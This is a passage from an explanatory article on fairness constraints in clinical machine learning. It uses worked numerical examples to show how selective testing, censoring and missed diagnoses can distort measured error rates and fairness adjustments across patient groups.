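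Hardt and colleagues solve the problem with a randomised threshold. The programme invites everyone in group A with a score of at least 0.4 and holds a lottery that gives each of the rest a 20% chance of an invitation. Below 0.4 there are 50 patients who will have a hospital stay and 740 who will not. On average the lottery picks 10 of the 50 and 148 of the 740, which brings the totals to 160 and 208, the same as in group B, so both rates match. But the programme now invites 128 more people in group A who don't need it, and nobody in group B is better off.

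Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting thresholds after a model is trained can be optimal. If the original score is the best possible estimate of risk from the inputs and group membership, no model that satisfies equal opportunity or equalised odds has a lower expected loss than the best rule derived from that score under the same criterion. If the score is close to the best possible one, the derived rule is close to optimal. Hardt and colleagues assume that developers know the true relation between score, group and outcome.

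### Why the criteria conflict

Equalising one measure can make another unequal. Paulus and Kent's hypothetical test from the first section satisfies equalised odds, but its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, differs between the groups because the outcome is more common in one of them.

Among 100 patients in the first group, the test flags 16 of the 20 who have the outcome and 16 of the 80 who do not, so the positive predictive value is 16/32, or 50%. Among 100 patients in the second group, it flags 24 of 30 and 14 of 70, which gives 24/38, or about 63%. Among unflagged patients, about 6% have the outcome in the first group and about 10% in the second.

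In general, if p is the share of patients with the outcome,

positive predictive value = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If p differs between groups and the two rates do not, the predictive value has to differ, unless the test makes no false alarms or catches nobody.

The developers could instead require a result to mean the same in both groups. Paulus and Kent calculate that the false positive rate in the second group would then have to rise from 20% to about 39%. The true positive rate would also rise, to about 90%. More patients who need care would get it, but the model would wrongly flag nearly twice as many healthy patients.

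This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. A 2016 investigation found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received higher risk scores than White defendants. The developers replied that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. Both statements can be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups. Mathematicians then showed that when outcome rates differ, no score can satisfy both criteria unless it predicts perfectly. Paulus and Kent consider the choice between the criteria a value judgment.

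In medicine, the choice of fairness constraint should depend on which error does more harm. If a care programme mainly fails by overlooking people who need help, equal true positive rates matter most. If doctors read the score as a probability and discuss it with patients, calibration in every group matters more.

### What constraints have done in clinical data

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah ran the broadest clinical test, using records from Stanford's hospitals (198,644 patients), a US insurance database (about 8 million) and a Boston intensive care unit (26,170). They predicted outcomes including death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days, and defined groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. For each of the 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute, they trained neural networks with six kinds of penalty and ten values of λ, from 0.001 to 10.

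The penalties usually reduced the gap they targeted. But with few exceptions, the penalties for equal opportunity and equalised odds made predictions worse within every group, and worse still as λ increased. Calibration generally deteriorated too. In one case, a strong penalty meant to equalise readmission scores between men and women who were readmitted left those scores slightly further apart than no penalty did.

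Penalties for demographic parity, which asks for the same distribution of scores in each group regardless of outcome, had more varied effects. One of them raised the AUC for readmission among Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it is fragile because it rests on roughly 45 readmissions. The Stanford data included 7,813 Black patients, about 6% of whom were readmitted, and the test set held a tenth of all patients. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah also caution that using penalties may overstate how much performance must be lost to achieve fairness, since methods that set a limit on the gap might achieve the same equality with a smaller loss.

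A lower AUC does not necessarily mean worse decisions. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) therefore examined whether fairness methods led to better treatment. Its models predicted the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, which doctors use to decide who should take a statin. US guidelines use risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%.

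The study measured net benefit, which credits a model for treating people who would have had the disease and subtracts a penalty, set by the treatment threshold, for treating people who would not. A doctor who treats at a risk of 7.5% accepts about 12 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one (0.925/0.075), so the standard version counts each unnecessary treatment as about a twelfth of a necessary one. The study adapted this measure by assuming that statins reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion, 27.5%.

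If a statin is worth taking at a risk of 7.5% for patients in every group, then the best threshold is a true risk of 7.5% in every group. A group with more high-risk patients will then have higher true and false positive rates, even with an ideal model. To equalise those rates, doctors would have to treat some patients whose risk is too low to justify it, or leave untreated some whose risk is high enough.

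The results fit this argument. A weak penalty for equalised odds did little harm and improved calibration, because the original model had overestimated risk. A strong penalty clearly reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. Most of the loss came from miscalibration. Predicted risks bunched around the average, so a score of 7.5% no longer meant a 7.5% risk. Choosing new thresholds to correct for this recovered most of the lost benefit, but differences in error rates returned and were at least as large as without the penalty. With thresholds corrected this way, no fairness method gave any group more net benefit than an ordinary model trained on everyone.

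This is strong evidence against equalising error rates by default when doctors can decide each patient's treatment individually. It is less informative about a programme with too few places, because Pfohl, Xu and colleagues assume that doctors can treat everyone above the threshold. They also assume that recorded outcomes are equally reliable in every group.

Some studies have reduced gaps between groups substantially. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues used 366,825 episodes of outpatient opioid addiction treatment from 2015 to 2019 to predict which patients would drop out early. A clinic could use such predictions to decide whom to call or offer extra counselling. Their best model used boosted decision trees and had an AUC of only 0.69. Its false positive rate was 26.8 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients, although their recorded dropout rates were much closer,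 at about 60% for Black patients and 53% for White patients.

| Method | Stage | Black–White gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.8 points |
| Reweighing | Before training | 3.2 points |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | During training | 4.5 points |
| Group-specific thresholds | After training | 1.4 points |

Threshold adjustment worked much less well for a neural network, where it left a gap of about 20 points. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues suggest that the network's probabilities were too close to 0 or 1 for a change of threshold to matter much. They think the best method depends on an organisation's technical capacity and whether it can retrain its model.

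In an earlier success, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) trained a model to screen for COVID-19 in English emergency departments, as reported in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*. They trained it at hospitals in Oxford with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct classifications and penalises wrong ones. They designed the rewards to reduce differences between ethnic groups, then tested the model at three other hospital trusts. At all three, true positive rates varied less across ethnic groups than with an ordinary neural network. At Bedfordshire, for example, their standard deviation fell from 5.9 to 3.0 percentage points. False positive rates also became more even at two trusts, but less even at the third.

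The improvement carried over to hospitals not used in training, which few studies of this kind can show. But the fairer model also raised more false alarms, wrongly flagging 31% of uninfected patients at Bedfordshire and 49% at Portsmouth, compared with 20% and 37% for the ordinary network. Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to patients from smaller ethnic groups, but this did not improve equalised odds. Unlike the weights used in reweighing, these did not depend on the outcome, so they did not correct for differences in how often each group had it.

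### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worse-served group does better, the better-served group does worse, or both. In levelling down, the better-served group does worse and the other gains nothing. The formula permits this because R depends only on the difference between the groups' true positive rates, so it is zero whether both rates are 80% or both are 60%. The loss term favours 80%, but if the model cannot reach 80% in both groups, a large enough λ makes it worthwhile to lower the better rate.

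Hardt and colleagues show that under equalised odds, for any false positive rate, the best true positive rate that all groups can share is the one available to the worst-served group. The lottery in the care programme is an example of this limit. They regard the limit as an advantage, because a decision maker who wants better results for anyone must first improve predictions for the worst-served group, perhaps by collecting better data. The argument is most convincing when errors harm the decision maker, as when a bank turns away good customers. In a hospital, much of the harm falls on patients, who cannot improve the model.

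The gap and ratio reported in the opioid study imply that the boosted-tree model's false positive rate was about 57% for Black patients and 30% for White patients. After the threshold adjustment, both rates were just under 40%. White patients received more false alarms and Black patients far fewer, so the adjustment transferred errors between groups and was not pure levelling down. In other comparisons, the gap closed but error rates rose in both groups, which is hard to defend on any view of fairness.

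Whether a loss to one group is acceptable depends partly on whether it benefits anyone else. When places are scarce, giving more of them to group B means giving fewer to group A, and that may be the purpose. But group B gains nothing if the model only becomes less accurate for group A.

An alternative, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest error, instead of the difference between groups. Making predictions worse for the better-served group then achieves nothing. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues tested this approach on the statin decision. It improved calibration in some groups, but after threshold correction it did no better than ordinary training for any of them.

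### What the formula takes as given

Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the outcome, the group and the score, and not on how these came about. They show the limits of such criteria with two hypothetical scores. One combines relevant information, such as a person's financial history, with a proxy for group membership, such as the languages spoken at home. The other uses only income, which directly affects whether people repay a loan but differs between groups. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second. Yet Hardt and colleagues construct a case in which outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both situations, so no test that uses only those three quantities can distinguish them. Access to the inputs does not help either, unless one knows what they mean or makes assumptions about what causes what.

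Their method also treats the outcome in the data as the true one. In clinical use, the loss compares predictions with the recorded outcome yᵢ and sums over only the N patients in the data. For equal opportunity, R compares only patients whose records show the outcome. Reweighing uses recorded frequencies, and group thresholds depend on recorded true and false positive rates. A constraint on recorded data can sometimes undo a distortion in them, but only under conditions that the optimisation cannot check.

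A patient who needed care but has no recorded hospital stay therefore counts as not having needed it, and flagging that patient increases both the loss and the false positive rate. In the first section's example of residual unfairness, the score flagged 80% of patients with recorded hospital stays in each group, so an equal-opportunity penalty is already zero. Raising λ from 0.1 to 10 would add nothing to the total and would not lead training to change the model, even though the model flags only 60% of the patients in group B who needed more care.

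## When some patients never enter the data

A fairness constraint can only compare patients whose outcomes are on record. Hospitals often find out whether a patient has a disease only if a doctor orders a test, so nobody knows the outcomes of untested patients. Censoring, which machine-learning researchers also call the selective labels problem, occurs when an earlier decision like this keeps some patients' outcomes out of the data. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) note in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias.

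Doctors test patients who seem ill, and they may require stronger signs of illness in one group than in another. If they chose whom to test at random, censoring would only make the data set smaller. Because they don't, developers who equalise true positive rates among tested patients can create a gap between the groups' rates among patients as a whole.

### How equal rates among tested patients can hide a gap

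Suppose groups A and B each include 100 patients who have a disease. A model gives each patient a low, middle or high score, and the distribution of scores is the same in both groups. Doctors have tested everyone in group A, but in group B they have tested all the high scorers and few of the others.

| | Low score | Middle score | High score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients in each group | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
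| Ill patients tested, group A | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Ill patients tested, group B | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The developers want a true positive rate of 60% in both groups. In group A they get it by flagging everyone with a middle or high score, which catches 60 of the 100 tested patients who are ill. In group B they get it by flagging only high scorers, which catches 30 of 50. The model now satisfies equal opportunity on the available data. But when the hospital applies it to everyone, it catches 60 of the 100 ill patients in group A and only 30 of the 100 in group B.

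The adjustment created this gap. If the developers had flagged middle and high scorers in both groups, the model would have caught 60% of ill patients in each. But the rates in the data would have been 60% in group A and 80% in group B (40 of 50), which looks like predictive bias against group A. Raising group B's threshold equalizes the rates in the data, but the model then catches a smaller share of all ill patients in group B than in group A.

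The error comes from which patients are missing, not how many. If doctors had tested half of group B's ill patients at every score level, the data would have included 50 of them (20 low scorers, 15 middle and 15 high). Flagging middle and high scorers would then have caught 30 of the 50, or 60%, which is the correct rate. Kallus and Zhou prove more generally that if a person's chance of entering the data depends only on group membership, the gap in true positive rates is the same in the data as in the target population. They expect this condition to hold rarely, because selection usually also depends on other characteristics.

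### Kallus and Zhou's model

In the notation from the first section, Z = 1 for the tested patients in the example and T = 1 for everyone. Equal opportunity on the training data means that ε, group a's true positive rate minus group b's, is zero for Z = 1. We want to know ε for T = 1.

Let F(θ) be the share of ill patients whom a threshold θ misses. For group a, the difference between this share in the two populations is

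Δₐ(θ) = Fₐ(θ) among Z = 1 − Fₐ(θ) among T = 1.

This is the same as the true positive rate in the target population minus the rate in the training data. It is negative if the model catches fewer ill patients in practice than the data suggest. Proposition 1 states that if thresholds θₐ and θ_b give the two groups equal true positive rates in the training data, then in the target population

ε = Δₐ(θₐ) − Δ_b(θ_b).

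Both groups start from the same rate, so any gap in the target population must come from a difference in how much their rates change. In the example, group A's rate stays at 60%, so its Δ is 0. Group B's rate falls from 60% to 30%, so its Δ is −0.30. The gap is 0 − (−0.30), or 30 percentage points. But censoring need not produce unfairness. If it had lowered both rates by 30 points, the model would have been worse than it seemed, but equally so for both groups.

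### Disparate benefit of the doubt

In Kallus and Zhou's analysis, which group loses depends on what they call "disparate benefit of the doubt." A bank gives applicants the benefit of the doubt when it lends to people with mediocre credit scores. A doctor does the same when ordering a test for a patient who does not look obviously ill.

In the strong form, past decisions shifted the two groups' scores in opposite directions. Among people with the outcome, group a's scores are lower in the training data than in the target population and group b's are higher, though one group's may be unchanged. "Lower" means that, at every threshold, at least as large a share of scores falls below it in the training data as in the target population. Δₐ is then never negative and Δ_b is never positive, so ε cannot be negative. No choice of thresholds that equalises the rates on the training data can favour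 group b, and at least one such choice harms it. The example meets this condition, since group A's scores are the same in both populations and group B's tested patients have higher scores than group B as a whole.

Kallus and Zhou concede that the strong form may seldom occur. A bank that wants its loans repaid will favour higher scores in every group, and doctors will favour patients who look ill. The weak form covers cases in which selection raises scores in both groups, but more in group b. It requires Δₐ(θ) > Δ_b(θ′) for every pair of thresholds within some range. Any equal-opportunity rule with both thresholds in that range then disadvantages group b.

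Suppose doctors also skip half of group A's 40 low scorers. In group B, they test all the high scorers but only 5 low and 5 middle scorers. The tested patients now look sicker than average in both groups. Flagging middle and high scorers in group A catches 60 of 80 tested patients, and flagging high scorers in group B catches 30 of 40, so both rates are 75%. Among all ill patients, the rates are again 60% and 30%.

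Stricter screening disadvantages a group a second time by making its patients look easy to diagnose. Doctors did not test the ill patients whom the model would find hardest to catch, so those patients don't count as misses. The model's true positive rate for the group therefore looks better than it is, and a developer who wants equal rates gives the group a stricter threshold than it should have. In a simulation of loan approvals, Kallus and Zhou found that every rule that equalised the true positive rate at a level between 58% and 95% on the training data disadvantaged the group that was already worse off.

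However, the direction of the harm depends on who is left out of the data. In an experiment with credit card data, Kallus and Zhou removed the 10% of cardholders with the lowest incomes, and equalising the rates then disadvantaged younger people over a range of thresholds. When they removed the 10% with the lowest income per dependent, equalising the rates disadvantaged older people. Knowing that a group is generally disadvantaged is therefore not enough to predict how censoring will affect it.

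### The stop-and-frisk study

Kallus and Zhou's main real-world test uses data from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, under which police could stop people in the street on reasonable suspicion and search them. In 2011 they stopped around 600,000 people, and about 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime. The records cover only people whom police stopped, so a model trained on them has no direct evidence about anyone else.

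Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression to predict whether someone suspected of carrying a weapon was innocent. They then set thresholds so that the model would wrongly target the same share of innocent people in every racial group. Among people in the training data, that share was 11% for all groups. In the city's population, they estimated that it would be 11% for White people, 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for White Hispanic people. Requiring equalised odds instead only narrowed the differences, with rates of 15% for White people and 22% for White Hispanic people.

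The figures for the city are estimates that rest on two assumptions. Kallus and Zhou took the distribution of race and police precinct from census data, and assumed that residents resemble stopped people of the same race and precinct in every other recorded respect, including the officers' reasons for suspicion. This is hard to believe, because officers stop people who seem suspicious to them, and most residents presumably seem less so. The second assumption is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether officers stopped someone is unrelated to whether that person had a weapon. The study shows that the mechanism can produce sizeable gaps with realistic data, but the exact percentages are uncertain. It also concerns policing, where being flagged is a harm, whereas being flagged for a medical test is often a benefit.

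### When doctors know more than the record shows

The second assumption matters even more in medicine. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) distinguishes three ways outcomes can be missing. They are missing completely at random if patients are tested at random. They are missing at random if testing depends only on information in the record, such as age and earlier diagnoses. They are missing not at random if testing also depends on something related to the disease but not recorded, such as how much pain a patient seems to be in.

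Kallus and Zhou usually interpret their results assuming that outcomes are missing at random. Under this assumption, a model can learn the correct risk for each type of patient from those who were tested, and only the group thresholds are wrong. If doctors use unrecorded information to decide whom to test, the risk estimates may be wrong too.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found strong evidence that doctors do use such information. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery, the cause of most heart attacks, in 2.9% of visits. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, then applied it to everyone. Doctors had tested only 38% of all patients whose predicted risk was as high as that of the top fifth of tested patients.

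The model's predictions alone could not show that the doctors were wrong. They implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested would find 2,738 more blockages, in a sample where doctors had found 266. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added electrocardiograms, which doctors had seen but the model had not used, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had one. Many untested patients were at lower risk than their records suggested.

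But doctors had also missed people who were ill. Of the 0.15% of untested patients with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% died or had another major cardiac event within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when this risk is above 2%, and rates were well above that in several larger risk groups too. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared patients who happened to arrive during shifts that tested more or fewer people. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least. This comparison is the best evidence that some of the missing outcomes were treatable disease, since it does not depend on the model's risk estimates being right.

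Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied medical error, not differences between groups, but their results rule out two simple assumptions for filling in missing outcomes: that untested patients are like tested patients with the same records, and that untested patients are all healthy.

Unrecorded information can reverse a model's ranking of patients. Schubert and colleagues trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using 2,437 emergency visits in which the patient had cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test for blocked arteries. The models predicted which of these patients would need a stent or bypass with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77. In 65,854 visits where doctors had ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the models' AUC for death or another major cardiac event within 30 days was between 0.38 and 0.48. The models tended to give lower scores to patients who went on to have an event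 than to those who did not.

This is probably because some heart disease does not show up on an electrocardiogram. A patient with a normal trace is usually catheterised only if something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms or a worrying blood test. Among catheterised patients, a normal trace can therefore be a sign of disease, and the models learn to treat it as one, even though it is reassuring in untested patients.

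The outcomes differed between the two populations, which could account for some of the drop. But that difference cannot explain the contrast between two models trained at a Chinese hospital, which Schubert and colleagues also evaluated on the same untested patients. The model for heart attacks caused by a fully or almost fully blocked artery, which often leave signs on the trace, had an AUC of 0.71. The model for unstable angina, which may leave no sign, had an AUC of 0.31.

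Selective testing can also distort what a model learns about ordinary patient characteristics, such as age. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, used data on 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, 51% of whom had a mammogram in the following ten years. Without outside information on breast cancer rates, their model learned that risk rises and then falls with age, although it actually keeps rising. Britain invites women for screening from the age of 50, so a younger woman who has a mammogram often has a particular reason. The youngest tested women were therefore at unusually high risk for their age. When the researchers required the model to match the known cancer rate of about 2% among all the women, it learned a more plausible trend.

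If the missing outcomes could be almost anything, the data can only place a model's true positive rate within a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses accuracy and fairness this way, considering every admissible pattern of missing outcomes. Suppose that in the first example the hospital left 250 patients in group B untested, none of whom had a high score. If none of them were ill, the model's true positive rate in group B would be 60% (30 of 50). If all of them were, it would be 10% (30 of 300). The test results alone could not show that the actual rate is 30%.

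### When strict screening raises a group's scores

Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that the more biased past decisions were against a group, the more a model trained on the resulting data may favour that group. They call this bias reversal, and it seems to contradict Kallus and Zhou's conclusion.

Suppose two groups each have 100 patients, all with identical records. In each group, 20 patients look ill to a doctor, and 10 of those 20 have the disease. Of the other 80, 4 have it, so the true risk is 14%. Doctors test all 100 patients in group A, but only the 20 who look ill in group B. A model trained on the test results, with group as an input, will estimate the risk at 14% for group A and 50% for group B. If the hospital uses the model to decide whom to test, patients in group B will have priority over patients in group A with the same records.

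Rambachan and Roth prove their result for a model trained only on selected people, with correct outcomes for them and inputs that identify each person's group. The decision maker must also have used information missing from the record. Their examples concern police searches, hiring and lending. The effect reverses if developers train the model to predict the past decision, or if they count everyone who was not selected as a negative case, as often happens with untested patients in hospital data.

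The two results differ because Kallus and Zhou describe scores that are typically right, where the harm comes from adjusting thresholds on a distorted sample, while Rambachan and Roth describe scores that are too high, with no fairness adjustment. A developer who then equalised true positive rates among tested patients might raise group B's threshold and cancel its accidental advantage. A higher score is also not necessarily more accurate. In the example, group B's estimated risk is more than three times too high, which could lead to many unnecessary tests. Rambachan and Roth's result is a good reason not to assume that censoring always harms the group that doctors tested less, but it does not make censored data safe to use.

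### How much testing differs between groups

These arguments matter in practice only if doctors' testing decisions differ between groups. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing*, measured such differences at two American teaching hospitals. They paired visits by Black and White emergency patients who had the same age, sex, main complaint and urgency score. This gave them 94,320 visits at a Boston hospital and 141,510 at one in Michigan.

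| Test | White minus Black testing rate, Boston | White minus Black testing rate, Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin (a marker of heart damage) | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

Before matching, the gap in blood count testing at the Boston hospital was 9.1 points, so differences in age, sex, complaint and urgency accounted for most of it. The remaining gaps are small, and for troponin, doctors tested Black patients more often. The gap in the worked example was far larger, since doctors tested all of group A's ill patients and half of group B's. But ill patients are a minority of those in an emergency department, so a small difference in overall testing rates could hide a larger one among them. Nobody can measure that difference directly, because it would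 require knowing which untested patients had the disease.

Balachandar and colleagues estimated whether women had fewer mammograms than their cancer risk would warrant. Their estimates suggested that Black and Asian women did, but the data included too few of them to be sure there was any difference. Women with a high genetic risk also had fewer mammograms than expected, perhaps because their doctors did not have the genetic results. There is thus good evidence that doctors leave many outcomes unobserved and that testing rates differ somewhat by race, but much less direct evidence that censoring has made a particular clinical model unfair to a particular group.

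### When the model decides whom to test

Once a hospital uses a model to choose whom to test, the model's decisions determine which outcomes enter the next data set. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) analyses repeated decisions of this kind, with lending as its main example. It proves that a fairness gap of zero among accepted people does not guarantee a gap of zero in the whole population. For equal opportunity, the gap among accepted people is always zero, however unfair the decisions are, because everyone with a known outcome was accepted.

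Suppose the hospital in the worked example now tests only the patients the adjusted model flags, and next year's patients are like this year's. Doctors will find the disease in 60 patients in group A and 30 in group B. Because the model will have flagged all of them, its measured true positive rate will be 100% in both groups. The new data will also contain twice as many cases from group A as from group B, although the disease is equally common in both.

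## When the recorded outcome is not the illness or the need

Many developers keep untested patients in the data and count them as healthy. Some of these patients are ill, so their recorded outcome is wrong. If these errors are more common in one group than in another, the data have label bias, a gap between the recorded outcome and the target outcome that differs between groups.

Label bias can also arise when doctors see a patient but miss the disease, or recognise it years late. Developers can introduce it by choosing a proxy, an outcome that is easy to find in the data but differs from what the decision is about, such as the cost of care instead of the need for it.

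### Untested patients who count as healthy

In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) write y = 1 for a patient who has the disease and t = 1 for a patient who had the test. If the test is accurate and untested patients count as healthy, the model learns from the label

ỹ = y × t.

An ill patient without a test therefore has the same label as a healthy patient.

Developers have practical reasons for counting untested patients as not having the disease. Reading every patient's chart would cost too much, and a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to anyone else. Sometimes the definition of the disease requires it. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Several definitions of sepsis rely on a blood culture, so under those definitions a patient who never had one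 does not have sepsis.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens use the term "disparate censorship" when doctors test one group less often than another overall, and "undertesting" when doctors do so at the same level of risk. If doctors test 30% of group A and 20% of group B, but group B is younger and healthier, there may be no undertesting. If they test 30% of both groups although group B is at higher risk, they are probably undertesting group B. Undertesting produces wrong labels only when some of the patients who go untested as a result are ill.

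A model trained on wrong labels can still rank patients equally well in two groups, even if doctors undertest one of them. This happens when both groups have the same mix of inputs and the same inputs imply the same risk in each, because the inputs then do not distinguish the groups.

The result changes if one group has more high-risk patients. In simulations, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens gradually tightened doctors' standard for testing the high-risk group, and the difference in AUC between the groups grew. When they tightened the standard for the low-risk group instead, the difference never exceeded 0.01, even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases. The high-risk group contains most of the ill patients, so undertesting it produces many more wrong labels.

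A gap can also appear when the same inputs imply different risks in different groups. Heart attacks, for example, may cause different symptoms in women than in men. If doctors order tests mainly for symptoms typical of men, they will test some women at low risk and overlook others at high risk. A model trained on the results will rank women by risk in the wrong order. The order could still be right if sicker women were always more likely to be tested.

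The result for the low-risk group offers limited reassurance, because the AUC measures only ranking. When doctors miss nearly every case in a group, a model can rank that group's patients correctly and still give them probabilities that are far too low. The proofs also assume that the inputs separate ill from healthy patients perfectly, which real clinical inputs rarely do.

The practical effect depends on how unequal testing is. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients at a Boston hospital. Doctors ordered blood counts, blood cultures, chest X-rays and several other tests less often for Black patients. The comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not prove undertesting.

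The later matched study of emergency visits described in the previous section found much smaller differences at the same hospital. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues report that 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of comparable Black patients had a blood culture. If the same share of cultures were positive in both groups, the records would contain about 8% fewer infections among Black patients. This difference in blood culture testing probably has a modest effect on the labels.

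Testing differences can also go in the other direction, as they did for troponin. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) studied 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis at the same hospital. After adjustment for severity and other factors, Black patients had 19% higher odds than White patients of having lactate, a marker of septic shock, measured on the first day. However, the study included only patients whose records already met a definition of sepsis, so it cannot show whether doctors had failed to test others for sepsis.

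### Missed and late diagnoses

Some patients see a doctor several times before anyone recognises their disease, so testing more patients would not remove every wrong label. Suppose a model predicts who will develop kidney disease within five years. A patient who falls ill in year three but is not diagnosed until year seven will count as healthy.

Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, studied diagnostic delays that differ between groups. In simulated data, the underdiagnosed group had 1.34 times as many cases as an uncorrected model predicted. In health records used to predict chronic kidney disease, the corresponding ratio for patients without diabetes was 1.55. Correcting for late diagnosis brought both ratios close to 1. The kidney figure is less certain because real records do not show how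 many patients had undiagnosed disease.

Doctors can also overdiagnose disease in one group, as they do with thyroid and breast cancer in affluent communities. Paulus and Kent warn that a model trained on these diagnoses could direct more screening to the same communities. Doctors there would then find still more cancers, which would seem to confirm the model's predictions.

### How missed cases distort error rates

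Missed diagnoses can make a fair model look unfair or hide a model's unfairness. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a disease. Doctors have diagnosed all 200 in group A but only 120 in group B, so 80 ill patients in group B count as healthy.

Suppose also that a model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients in both groups, and that it flags ill patients in group B at the same rate whether or not they have been diagnosed.

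| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Patients with a diagnosis flagged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |
| Patients without a diagnosis flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 144 of 880 (16.4%) |

The model treats both groups equally, but its recorded false positive rate is 10% in group A and 16.4% in group B. The extra false positives recorded in group B are 64 ill patients whom the model correctly flagged but doctors had missed.

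A developer who trusts the records might raise group B's threshold to bring its false positive rate down to 10%. Suppose that at the new threshold the model flags 60% of group B's ill patients and 5% of its healthy ones. Among the 880 patients without a diagnosis, it flags 48 who are ill and 40 who are healthy, for a total of 88, or 10%. But it flags only 120 of the 200 ill patients in group B, 40 fewer than before.

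Equalised odds would rule out this adjustment, because the recorded true positive rates would now be 80% and 60%. The developers could instead keep both true positive rates at 80% and raise group A's false positive rate to 16.4%, using the kind of lottery Hardt and colleagues describe. The model would then flag about 51 more healthy people in group A to match errors in group B that appear only in the records.

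The score would also look miscalibrated, seeming to overstate risk in group B. The model flags 240 patients in each group, and 160 of those in group A have a diagnosis, compared with only 96 in group B. A developer who recalibrated the score against the records would lower group B's scores.

Suppose the model is better at finding ill patients whom doctors diagnosed than those they missed. It flags 180 of group A's 200 ill patients. In group B, it flags 108 of the 120 ill patients with a diagnosis but only 20 of the 80 without one.

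| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with a diagnosis flagged | 180 of 200 | 108 of 120 |
| Ill patients without a diagnosis flagged | – | 20 of 80 |
| Recorded true positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| Actual true positive rate | 90% | 64% |

This model satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded data, yet it misses 72 ill patients in group B and only 20 in group A. It can also satisfy equalised odds. If it flags 80 of the 800 healthy patients in group A and 68 of the 800 in group B, the recorded false positive rate is 10% in both groups. In group B, the 20 ill but undiagnosed patients it flags are counted as false positives along with the 68 healthy ones, which makes 88 of the 880 patients recorded as healthy.

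Doctors missed the same 80 patients in both examples. The difference lies in whether an ill patient's chance of having a diagnosis is related to the score. If m is the share of a group's ill patients whom doctors missed, then

actual true positive rate = (1 − m) × rate among diagnosed patients + m × rate among missed patients.

For group B in the second example, this is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 25%, or 64%. When the two rates on the right are equal, as in the first example, the recorded true positive rate is correct however many cases doctors miss. The recorded false positive rate is still wrong, because it counts some correctly flagged patients as false alarms. When the model does worse on missed patients, the recorded true positive rate is too high.

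The records give the model's detection rate only for diagnosed patients. If the model flags 90% of them, but 40% of all patients with the illness are undiagnosed, its actual detection rate could be anywhere from 54%, if it flags none of the undiagnosed patients, to 94%, if it flags all of them.

In practice, diagnosis and score are probably related. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed, and they also have fewer of the earlier visits, test results and prescriptions that a model uses to estimate risk. Illness with unusual symptoms may be hard for both doctors and models to recognise. A model that uses information doctors did not, such as a subtle pattern in a scan, might do better on the patients they missed.

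### What a model learns from wrong labels

Training on diagnoses can make matters worse, because the model learns to predict who will be diagnosed. Suppose doctors miss no ill patients in group A but miss 40% at random in group B, and the inputs reveal each patient's group. A patient with a 40% risk of illness then has a 40% chance of a diagnosis in group A and a 24% chance in group B. At a threshold of 30%, a model that perfectly predicts the chance of a diagnosis will flag the patient in group A but not the one in group B, even though both have the same risk of illness.

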